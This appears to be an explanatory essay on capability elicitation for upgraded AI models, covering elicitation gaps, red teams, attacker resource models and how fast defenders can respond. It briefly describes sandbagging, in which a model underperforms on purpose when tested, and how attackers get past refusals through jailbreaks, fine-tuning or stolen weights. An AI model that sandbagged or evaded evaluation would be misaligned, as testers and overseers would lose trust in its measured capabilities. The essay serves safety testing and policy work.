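# Finding an upgraded AI model's full capability before it can be misused

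## What capability elicitation is, and why an upgrade calls for it again

Capability elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. Developers and government testers do it mainly for safety. Before people with harmful aims find out, they want to know whether a model could help someone do things like break into a hospital's network or culture a dangerous virus. Asking the model once in plain words is a poor test, because a model that fails a task in a chat window may succeed with the right tools, better instructions and a few hours of computing. A test score therefore depends on the testers' effort as well as on the model, and an upgrade, meaning any change that lets a model do more, can make the score out of date.

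### Building and running a model

A large language model computes its answers from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. All later training is called post-training, and it takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as programming problems with good solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use both to make models useful and to teach them to refuse dangerous requests.

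A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its inference compute is the computing it uses while working on a task, often counted in tokens. A model uses far more of it when it reasons at length or tries a problem fifty times than when it answers immediately. The model usually runs inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools such as a command line, keeps notes for it, and has it try again when something fails. People call a model that works through many steps this way an agent.

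Refusals make testing harder, because a model that declines to explain a weapon may or may not know how the weapon works. To avoid this problem, developers test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that a developer may teach helpfulness and refusal in the same training run, and must then build the helpful-only version specially. They argue that a model without refusals is the right one to test because attackers can get past refusals. An attacker can trick the public version into complying (a "jailbreak"), train the refusals away if the company sells fine-tuning as a service, or steal the weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify the weights without stealing them.

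### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. A model that could write working attack software but nearly always declines has the capability but not the propensity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide for developers who must comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the two separately as sources of risk. The capabilities it lists include offensive cyber skill and long-range planning, and the propensities include inventing facts and harmfully resisting a change of goals. The Code also has a heading for affordances, the circumstances in which a model operates, including the tools, computing power and physical systems it can use.

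How much each of these matters depends on where the harm would come from. In misuse, a person intends the harm, and the model provides skill that the person lacks or does the work faster. The Code's entries on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons mainly concern misuse, and both refer to lower barriers for malicious actors. Its entry on loss of control concerns a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. The model's own tendencies are a large part of that danger. In misuse, they are mostly an obstacle that the attacker will try to remove, so the first question is what the model could do for someone who had removed it.

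Testers use much the same techniques for misuse and for harm by the model itself, but they need a different stand-in for each. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes both. For misuse, a team of testers plays the human attacker, and the test is sound if the team is at least as able as the people it represents. For harm by the model itself, the developer has to build a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one might once in use. In either case, a model might sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose because it is being tested, and so appear less capable than it is.

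### The elicitation gap

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists practical elicitation techniques. Testers can write prompts that push the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They can give it a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, put the model inside a scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another's work. AISI's list doesn't include further training, but the European Commission's Code gives fine-tuning as one of its examples. The Code also asks developers to at least match the elicitation skill of the attackers they have in mind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that developers report using flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in tests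 on weapons of mass destruction, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test found and the capability that more effort could have drawn out of the same model. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 hacking exercises, and the model solves 30, refuses 20 and fails 50. The developer then runs a helpful-only version, which solves 12 of the 20 that the public version refused. With a better scaffold and ten times the tokens, it also solves 13 of the 50 failed exercises. The total rises to 55, so the first test had a gap of at least 25 points. If the developer had set a danger threshold of 50, the score that calls for stronger safeguards, the first test would have cleared a model that was already above it.

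The "at least" in that sum matters because the 55 reflects only a certain amount of work, and somebody with another idea might reach 65. Bowen and colleagues make the general point that a safety test can only give a lower bound on the risk, since nobody can be sure of having drawn out everything. Redwood Research, however, defines a capability evaluation by its purpose, which is to produce an upper bound on what a model will do in use. Both are right, and together they explain why elicitation is difficult. The person deciding on a release needs an upper bound, but each successful test only raises the lower bound. Getting from one to the other requires an argument about how hard the testers tried and who might try harder.

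This is an established worry among testers. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, already contained advice on getting a meaningful estimate despite possible elicitation gaps. *The Elicitation Game* is a study of how well various techniques uncover capabilities deliberately hidden in models. It starts from the observation that people have in many cases drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

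Some researchers use "elicitation" more narrowly. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves the word for training that makes a model more reliable at things already within its reach, and uses "creation" for training that brings new behaviour within reach. The paper adds that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so knowing the method isn't enough to tell which has happened. The distinction matters to scientists, but it matters less to someone guarding against misuse, because an attacker who can afford the training gets the result in both cases. The broad sense of "elicitation" covers both.

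### Kinds of upgrade

The simplest upgrade is a new model with new weights, but many others leave the base model unchanged. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gains that need no better base model into three classes. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The table lists the three classes alongside the ordinary kinds of upgrade.

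| Upgrade | Example | Do the weights change? | Class in Goemans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | A developer completes a new pre-training run | Yes | None: a gain in the model |
| Further general training | Reinforcement learning that teaches longer reasoning | Yes | None: a gain in the model |
| Narrow fine-tuning | A user trains the model on solved security exercises | Yes | Systems gain |
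| New tools or scaffold | The model gets a debugger and a code browser | No | Systems gain |
| More computing per task | The operator raises the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens | No | Inference gain |
| Restricted assets | An agency supplies a file of undisclosed software flaws | Not necessarily | Asset gain |

Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model works. It became important with the "reasoning" models of late 2024, because reinforcement learning had made models better at using long chains of thought. It also narrows the gap between the best models and the rest. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

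Systems gain comes from what people build around a model. These authors also count fine-tuning a model for a narrow use, though the label "non-model" fits fine-tuning badly because it changes the weights. Their leading example is Big Sleep, in which Google connected a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Attackers build such systems too. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Designing a scaffold takes skill, but anyone can copy the design once it is public.

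Asset gain arises when someone combines a model with resources that neither the developer nor the testers had, such as classified weapons protocols, non-public data on pathogens, or a government's own cyber training range. Few actors hold such assets, which limits the danger but also makes it hard to measure. The authors point to research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. This evidence is indirect at best, since specialised data need not be secret. The authors concede that outsiders cannot say how large the effect would be.

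They expect further kinds of gain later. A model might control a robot, or very many interacting copies might show new collective effects. Continual learning would be the hardest for testers to handle, because a model that keeps learning in use has no fixed weights to test. Today's language models are largely static, partly because training on new tasks tends to worsen performance on old ones.

Goemans and colleagues argue that non-model gains, such as those from better scaffolds or larger computing budgets, raise what ordinary actors can do, even if only the best models reach the highest level of capability. They are answering the objection that these gains are secondary because the base model limits what they can achieve. Big Sleep and the other striking demonstrations fit that objection, since they used models at or near the frontier. But the argument is persuasive for misuse, where much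 of the danger depends on how many people can do something. An old test result can also become outdated even if the base model is the main limit on performance, because non-model gains can still lift a model from just below a danger threshold to just above it.

### How a test result lapses

AISI has shown this by changing only the computing budget. On its collection of narrow cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the number of tokens allowed, and models solved around 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. A tester who stopped at one million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, in tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. When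 AISI later tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on such networks with a limit of 100 million tokens, it said it expected even better performance with a larger budget.

New methods have the same effect as larger budgets. Goemans and colleagues mention a technique for combining a model's own attempts that brought Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Anyone who had assessed the small model by the usual methods would have had to reassess it, even though its weights had not changed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI capabilities, therefore treats any single benchmark result as a snapshot in time, and it describes AISI's own practice the same way.

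METR (2024) notes that both the developer and malicious or reckless outsiders could improve a model after it is tested. The developer may keep refining it before the next round of tests, and outsiders are a particular concern if they have stolen the weights. METR proposed adding a safety margin to the first assessment to allow for these later gains. Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods advance, but notes that the developer can respond to the results only while the model stays secure on its own servers. Testers can keep re-examining an open-weight model, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

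The European Commission's Code requires developers who sign it to revise their risk report when a model's capabilities change materially, such as through further post-training, access to additional tools or an increase in inference compute. A marked improvement in testing methods is also a ground for revision, even if the model and everything around it are unchanged. A developer that makes a change itself must complete the new assessment before putting the change on the market.

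### The people who act on the result

Inside a developer, the result goes to the staff who decide whether a model is safe to offer. They can hold the model back, limit who may use it, add safeguards or withdraw it. The Code makes executives such as the head of research or of product responsible for managing the risk, and calls for someone who runs neither area, such as a chief risk officer, to oversee the process. Government testers have a different task. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* states that the institute's purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office receives risk reports from the Code's signatories.

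Defenders, most of whom have no part in AI development, also need to know what a new model can do. The maintainers of a widely used program need to know which flaws the model can find so that they can repair them first, and the model can help them do so. When AISI set several frontier models to look for weaknesses, each model found something worth patching. Routine review would probably have missed one of the findings, a faulty configuration that an attacker could exploit only by chaining five steps. Health authorities get less from a test. If it shows that a model can guide a novice through work with a pathogen, it doesn't also supply a fix, and the protection needed depends largely on others, such as the firms that sell synthetic DNA, which can screen orders.

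## What "maximum capability" can mean

Before releasing a new model, a developer would like to know the most it could ever do in anyone's hands. No test can measure this, because it would have to cover every prompt, tool, data set and training method that people might try, including those nobody has invented yet. Testers can instead estimate how well a particular kind of attacker could get the model to perform with a given amount of time and resources.

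### Why no test finds the ceiling

A lower bound on capability is a level the model certainly reaches, and an upper bound is a level it certainly doesn't exceed. One success is enough to establish a lower bound, but repeated failures don't establish an upper bound, because an untried method might still work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cyber security in which a low first score was not an upper bound. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Project Naptime, a scaffold from Google's security researchers, then raised the same model's score to 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several.

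Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that fails at parts of a dangerous task might learn them from material in its prompt, so even failing every part is weak evidence that it can't do the task. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raised the possibility that a model might one day use other models as tools, ones that didn't exist when testers examined it.

The graders' own ability is another limit. Mahran (2026) argues this formally in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, where the model and the evaluator each sort possible inputs into groups whose members they can't tell apart. For example, graders might be able to distinguish a plausible laboratory protocol from nonsense, but not a protocol that would work from a plausible one that would fail. A model that sees this finer difference and one that doesn't can then both pass the test, so the graders can't tell which is which. A model that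 can't tell plausible protocols from nonsense has to treat both alike, so it fails once the graders have tried enough examples. Passing therefore shows that a model draws at least the distinctions its graders draw, but not how many more it draws.

On this account, only better graders can raise the level that a test certifies, however hard the testers push the model. Mahran's proofs are about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for success at a task but not sufficient. They also assume the model can give any reply that its perception permits, even if a real model couldn't work that reply out. The argument is most relevant when people or other models grade written answers, or when the model might be sandbagging. In a hacking exercise, the testers can see whether the model compromised the target, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model couldn't have succeeded.

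### Average and best performance

"Best performance" is ambiguous. A benchmark usually reports an average over many tasks, with a small budget for each. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that early warning requires measuring the best case, which is what a model can do with enough resources to get around incidental obstacles such as a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. Its evaluations let people step in when the model meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested.

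Such trials are expensive, so testers seldom repeat them. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on having an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention by a person. Development used only $25 worth of tokens, while 97.5% of the money went on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The next person to do the same task can therefore spend far less than the first demonstration cost.

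Kapoor and colleagues describe a best-case run as showing the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve. In the stricter sense used here it is one more lower bound, since a better-equipped team might get further. It also says little about how often the model would succeed, and for this reason they recommend reporting success per dollar, or pass@k, alongside the best case. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

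pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. The 87% is the relevant figure for someone breaking into computers, who can easily try again and sees at once when an attempt has worked. Someone growing a pathogen may need months and scarce materials for each attempt, which would keep their chance much closer to 2%. An estimate of best performance therefore has to include how many attempts the actor can make and whether they could recognise a success.

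### Attainable capability

Attainable capability, written C(M, r, t), is the usable replacement for an absolute maximum. It is the best performance that an actor with resources r can get from model M within time t of getting access. The resources include money, computing power, data, skilled people and the methods they know, as well as the form of access, which may be a chat window, a fine-tuning service or the weights. Performance needs a stated measure, such as the share of a set of hacking exercises that the actor solves with the attempts the budget allows.

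C never falls when r or t grows, because an actor can always leave extra money or time unused. The absolute maximum is the level C would approach if both grew without limit. Nobody can run a test with unlimited r and t, but a test with fixed r and t is at least possible.

Goemans and colleagues propose a standard of this kind. They call the absolute ceiling an "increasingly elusive target" because exploring large computing budgets and many scaffolds takes so many resources. They report that developers are increasingly asking instead, "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" The actor should be chosen through threat modelling, the study of who might attack and how. The glossary of the European Commission's Code similarly describes the aim of elicitation as measuring what "can likely be attained".

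Security specialists already reason conditionally like this. RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use those classes to ask what protection a developer would need to keep a given technique from an adversary of a given class. They leave the developer to decide which adversaries to plan for. Goemans and colleagues caution that a developer applying their standard may still not foresee everything that people with the stated resources could achieve.

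### A red team as stand-in

A red team is a group of testers who stand in for human attackers. Redwood Research, which calls the method "human-bounding elicitation", gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. This team probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and its members are probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

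The argument has a simple form. Let the attackers have resources r₁ and time t₁, and the red team r₂ and t₂. If the red team has at least as much of everything that matters, then

C(M, r₁, t₁) ≤ C(M, r₂, t₂)

The best score the red team could have achieved would be an upper bound for attackers with the same resources, but the developer knows only the team's actual score, which may be lower. Suppose the danger threshold is 60 and the red team scores 55. If the team fell five points short of its own best, attackers with the same resources could still reach 60. So besides comparing resources, the developer needs either evidence that the team used its resources well or a safety margin for what it missed.

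Several premises support the argument:

- The red team matches the attackers in labour and skill, and has at least as good access to the model. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can have private advantages, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune, but only while nobody steals or publishes the weights.
- The test tasks resemble the real harmful task closely enough for the developer to extrapolate from one to the other.
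- The team has thought of the routes to harm that attackers would take. Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely, in 2024, that current tests overlooked important ones.
- The model and the conditions of its use stay fixed. Redwood Research calls this a "stationary" deployment.

That last premise holds only for a while. On the day of the test, the red team only has to be better than the attackers, not the whole open-source community, because both sides can read whatever the community has published. Over several years, however, thousands of researchers may find training methods and scaffolds that the team didn't think of, and the attackers will then have those too. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't assemble a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. It suggests repeating the tests and also forecasting improvements.

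### Four actors

The table applies the definition to four actors. The novice's resources are illustrative assumptions. The criminal group's figures come from the Code, and the state's come from RAND.

| Actor and access | Resources r | Time t | Does a developer's red team bound it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice with a chat interface | A subscription, a home computer, published jailbreaks | A few months of spare time | Usually yes |
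| Criminal group with an open-weight model | Ten professionals, up to €1 million, full control of the weights | Several months | Only if the team matches them in skill, money and working time |
| State with stolen weights | Up to about 1,000 specialists and $1 billion, plus secret data | Years | Not reliably |
| Public that finds a better scaffold | The ideas and computing of everyone with access | One year | No, though a later test can catch up |

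The novice is the easiest case. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, and a team with a helpful-only model doesn't have to spend time getting past refusals. The main complication is that there may be many novices, one of whom gets lucky, so the team has to be compared with all of them together, as in Redwood Research's example. The resulting bound may also be far too high, because an expert can spot and correct a wrong step in the model's advice that a novice may follow.

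The Commission's glossary provides an r and t for the criminal group under the heading "non-state external threats". It assumes that the group already has major infrastructure for cyber attacks, in addition to the people, time and money in the table. The definition describes a hostile operation against an organisation, so using it for elicitation extends it beyond that purpose. A group that wanted to fine-tune a model would also need machine-learning skill. OpenAI wrote its own description of an attacker for testing its open-weight gpt-oss models. Barnett and Thiergart observe that attackers are in essentially the same position as evaluators once the weights are public.

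Time is the most likely weak point here. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the Code, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. Ten criminals working for four months put in about 800 working days. A red team would need 40 equally skilled people to do as much in 20 business days, and extra people can't always make up for lost time, because one training run may have to finish before anyone knows what to try next. A developer could follow the Code's example and still give its testers much less time than the Code's own attacker has.

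The state's resources are harder to bound, partly because outsiders can't establish what they are. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups in its fourth class, and the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most in its fifth. The 1,000 specialists in the table belong to this fifth class and may have expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Both classes describe attempts to steal a model, so they are only a rough guide to the effort a state would put into using one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match such a state and point out that its real abilities are classified. A state may also hold restricted assets. A government agency with similar assets could in theory join the red team, but the result would hold only for states with comparable assets.

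Barnett and Thiergart suggest, however, that if a model doesn't greatly exceed human ability, a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to do the work directly than to get the model to do it. This doesn't apply if the model offers a new capability or large savings. A state could have reason to invest in drawing out the abilities of a model less skilled than its own experts if the model automated an attack on an unprecedented scale.

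Project Naptime illustrates the fourth case. The developer's red team may have done excellent work, but r now includes a scaffold that didn't exist when the team ran its test. A second test restores the comparison, because the team can use the new scaffold too. The danger is greatest between the scaffold's publication and the second test, and for an open-weight model it continues afterwards. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques like this. They think forecasting is most promising for gains from extra computing, which seem to follow regular trends, and harder for gains from scaffolds.

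### Who chooses r and t

One objection to this definition is that a developer can get the answer it wants by choosing r and t. Almost any model will look safe if the developer assumes a novice with a chat window and a weekend, but the same model may cross the danger threshold if the developer assumes ten professionals with six months. The absolute maximum has faults, but it leaves no room for this kind of choice.

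A developer can publish r and t, and others can check them. The Code partly supports this by tying elicitation to the attackers in the developer's own scenario. A developer whose scenario involves a criminal group therefore can't defend a test that only simulates a novice. The Future of Life Institute's edition also requires qualified, independent external evaluators with adequate time, computing power and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can do without them if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, or if its model counts as similar to one already judged safe.

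In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had said about elicitation and found that actual disclosure was much patchier. Google DeepMind had given figures that an outsider could assess, such as 10 to 50 attempts per task in cyber tests. OpenAI had said it used helpful-only models, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant", without specifying which test used which. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The comparison is almost a year old, but it shows that most of the eight had not done what the reply describes, although developers could do it.

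Publication would answer the objection well for novices and criminal groups, because police, security firms and academics know roughly what resources such attackers have. It would answer it less well for states, whose resources outsiders can only guess at. A developer could also report results for several budgets and durations. Readers could then see how quickly performance rises with effort, and wouldn't have to accept the developer's choice of a single attacker. Kapoor and colleagues similarly call for reporting costs and success per dollar.

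### What the actor could do without the model

Even an accurate value of C doesn't measure the danger by itself. A chemist who can already make a poison gains little from a model that explains how, so the danger depends on how much more the actor can do with the model than without it. Specialists call this the marginal risk.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains the idea with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is made up of the actor's resources, such as expertise, money, materials and equipment, and a model may add some of the missing rungs. The actor who gains most from a model is not necessarily the one who becomes dangerous. Suppose a harm requires 80 points of ability. With the model's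 help, a novice might rise from 10 to 40 and still be unable to cause the harm, while a well-equipped laboratory that rises only from 75 to 85 passes the gate.

Experiments with novices show that success on a written task may not carry over to laboratory work. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much later models would help.

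People who already have a laboratory face different obstacles. In August 2026, researchers reported using specialised AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This took expert staff, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening, none of which a chat subscription provides. Cyber attacks have fewer physical barriers because a model can work directly on code and networks. CSIS therefore recommends that government agencies compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model, which requires measuring each actor's starting point as well as the model's performance.

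## Why speed matters: the argument and its premises

An estimate of what attackers could get from a model is useful only if defenders have it before the attackers succeed. Suppose a developer finishes an upgraded model on day 0 and starts testing it. From then on, the defenders have to find any dangerous capability, decide what to do about it and put protection in place. The attackers have to get hold of the model, or of another just as good, and then work out how to do harm with it. The defenders are in time if

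E + D + R ≤ L + A

Each letter stands for a length of time:

- E is the elicitation time, which testers need to find the capability. They don't have to reach the model's ceiling, only to learn enough for someone to act.
- D is the decision time, from the test result to a decision about what to do.
- R is the response time, from that decision to working protection.
- L is the lead time, from the defenders' first access to the model to the attackers' first access to it or its equal.
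- A is the attacker time, which attackers need after getting access to reach harmful performance.

The left side is the day the protection starts to work, and the right side is the first day an attacker could do the harm. Each kind of protection needs its own calculation, because a developer may be able to add a filter to its own servers within days, while hospitals that depend on a vulnerable program may need months to repair it.

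The condition extends an older rule from computer security. In Winn Schwartau's "time-based security", a barrier has to hold for longer than the defenders take to detect an attack and respond. In his example, a jewellery store's alarm and the police together take 121 seconds. Robbers have that long to work if the window breaks at once, but a window that held for longer would defeat them. The store's defenders can start only when the robbery does, whereas an AI developer has the model before attackers do, and L is the length of that head start.

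Few people have recorded these times, even for ordinary break-ins. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examines a public database of 5,856 data breaches. Among the incidents involving hacking or malware, 150 had an exact figure for how long the victim took to notice, averaging 198 days. Only five had an exact figure for how long the thieves took to remove the data, and those figures ranged from two days to two months. The times are harder still to estimate for AI models, because E and A both change whenever someone invents a better method.

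### Three invented cases

The figures in this table are illustrations, in days, and don't describe any real model.

| Case | E + D + R | L + A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow repair | 14 + 7 + 60 = 81 | 10 + 21 = 31 | Too late by 50 |
| 2. Slow repair, with access restricted for 90 more days | 14 + 7 + 60 = 81 | 100 + 21 = 121 | In time by 40 |
| 3. Fast response | 14 + 1 + 2 = 17 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Too late by 2 |
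| 3, with faster testing | 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 | 10 + 5 = 15 | In time by 2 |

Faster elicitation decides the outcome when the response is quick, but hardly matters when the response takes months. In the slow case, even if the testers found the capability instantly, protection would arrive on day 67, which is 36 days too late. Restricting access would work, even if the testers took 54 days instead of 14. In the fast case, the developer has a filter ready and only has to switch it on, so saving four days in testing is enough to get protection in place in time.

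The exception is a result that arrives early enough to change L. In the slow case, the developer reaches its decision on day 21, but attackers have had the model since day 10. If testing and deciding had taken nine days, the developer could still have postponed the release by 90 days and turned the first case into the second. This works only while the developer controls the attackers' access, so it fails if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model.

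Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In her account, people know during this period what attackers will soon be able to do, so a gap nobody knows about is no use as a buffer. She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide access, which raises L, and by forecasting particular capabilities before they arrive. A good forecast lets defenders start work before day 0.

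Nobody knows the five times in advance, so whether the condition holds is a matter of probability. Suppose the defenders in the slow case expect to be 50 days late, and their estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 days. They have about a 5% chance of being in time, and saving ten days of testing raises it to 9%. In the fast case, with an expected delay of two days and a standard deviation of four, saving four days raises the chance from 31% to 69%. Each day saved raises the chance most when the expected delay is close to zero.

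E and A also tend to rise and fall together, because testers and attackers use many of the same methods. If testers find a capability in two days with ordinary prompts, attackers can probably do the same. Defenders gain when testers' speed comes from something attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model or a large computing budget. They can lose that advantage by publishing the scaffold that worked.

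The case for quick elicitation rests on four claims, each open to challenge: an upgrade can immediately raise dangerous capability, attackers explore the upgraded model as soon as they have access, protections take time to put in place, and choosing the right ones requires knowing what the model can do.

### Can capability jump?

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, is one of the better-documented examples of a jump. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model got through 12 of the 15 simulated networks it was set to attack in the company's Cyber Range, up from 8 for the previous Codex model. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. TechInformed reports a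 larger rise, from 27% to 76% in a few months, for OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden text to retrieve.

A sceptic can answer that capability mostly grows in small steps, so an attentive developer will see danger coming. Several results in the same system card support this view. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on professional capture-the-flag exercises, and on attacks against web applications it scored 90%, compared with its predecessor's 87%. An older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had already completed 9 of the 15 networks. Passing a Cyber Range scenario required only one success in 16 trials, so luck could add or remove a scenario. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found a clear gain over the previous Codex model in simulated network attacks, from 68% to 86%, but a small drop in finding and exploiting software flaws.

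Small steps can still carry a model over a danger threshold between one release and the next. OpenAI said of ChatGPT agent, a 2025 system that could browse the web and run programs, that each recent gain might look minor but together they could take the model over the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that warning signs reliably come first. Developers look for "precursor" capabilities, weaker skills that they expect to see before the dangerous ones. But the gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the interval between tests. The two may also appear together, for instance because a better elicitation method improves both.

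That last possibility is the most troubling for timing. Toner mentions the case in which a new technique suddenly makes models that are already widespread much better at hacking. Attackers then have access from the first day, so L is zero and defenders must do everything in the time the attackers take to do their work. The claim that capability can jump is therefore safest when it is about thresholds and new methods, and is often an exaggeration when it is about how a model's underlying skill usually grows.

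### How quickly do attackers explore?

There is little public evidence on how soon attackers start exploring a new model. The Chinese state-sponsored group that built a scaffold around Claude Code in 2025 was clearly willing to invest in the work, but that doesn't show how soon after a release such groups start.

Most attackers are also slower and poorer than developers. They pay for their computing, have to get past refusals, and risk being caught. An amateur might need many months or never succeed. A large A would make the condition easy to meet, so testers could take their time.

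Attackers have to be much slower than testers for the repair to be finished in time. Suppose the attackers in the slow case take three times as long as the testers, 42 days instead of 14. They still succeed on day 52, before the repair is finished on day 81. Attackers also have a narrower job, because they need only one dangerous use that works, while testers have to look for all of them.

The relevant A is also that of the fastest attacker. If 50 groups each have an independent 2% chance of succeeding within a month, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, because improving an existing model costs far less than training one. Goemans and colleagues point out that several outside teams, some with few resources, have built language models into systems that find software flaws. Those teams weren't attackers, but an attacker could do the same.

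This reply is strong for cyber attacks but weaker for biological weapons, because laboratory work adds weeks or months to A even if a group gets a good protocol on the first day. For most attackers in that field, a few more or fewer days of testing will seldom be decisive.

### How long does protection take?

OpenAI describes its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex as the result of a months-long effort across several teams. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, a monitor that reads prompts and outputs, penalties that build up against an account, and identity checks. Anthropic reports using more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave its servers. The weights are very large files, so a thief would have to copy them slowly or risk setting off an alarm.

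Protection outside the companies is likely to take longer. Toner's suggestions include helping critical infrastructure operators change their security practices, screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broader vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers the list only as a sketch. But most of the items are large projects that need money, staff and the cooperation of many organisations.

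Some protections, however, can be in place almost as soon as a developer decides to use them, such as withdrawing a model from its servers or sending risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also says it can respond rapidly to a new jailbreak by generating similar examples and training a new filter on them.

A developer can act that quickly only if someone has already built the filter, the monitor and the weaker fallback, and the model is running on the developer's own machines. The final switch is quick, but nearly all the preparation for it takes time. This is a reason to do as much of that preparation as possible before the model is finished, when its capability is still unknown.

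### Protection without proof

Many safety policies require safeguards only once a certain capability has been found. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, calls this an "if-then commitment". If a model has the capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays the model if they aren't ready. The aim is to prepare for serious risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Under such a policy, though, slow elicitation delays both the safeguards and any decision to hold the model back.

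The main objection to the case for speed is that a developer can assume, as a precaution, that the model is dangerous and begin work at once. Taken fully, this precaution removes E and D from the condition and leaves R ≤ L + A. The slow repair would still be late, because it takes 60 days and only 31 are available. But if the defenders had started 40 days before the model was finished, only 20 days of work would remain, and they would finish 11 days before the deadline.

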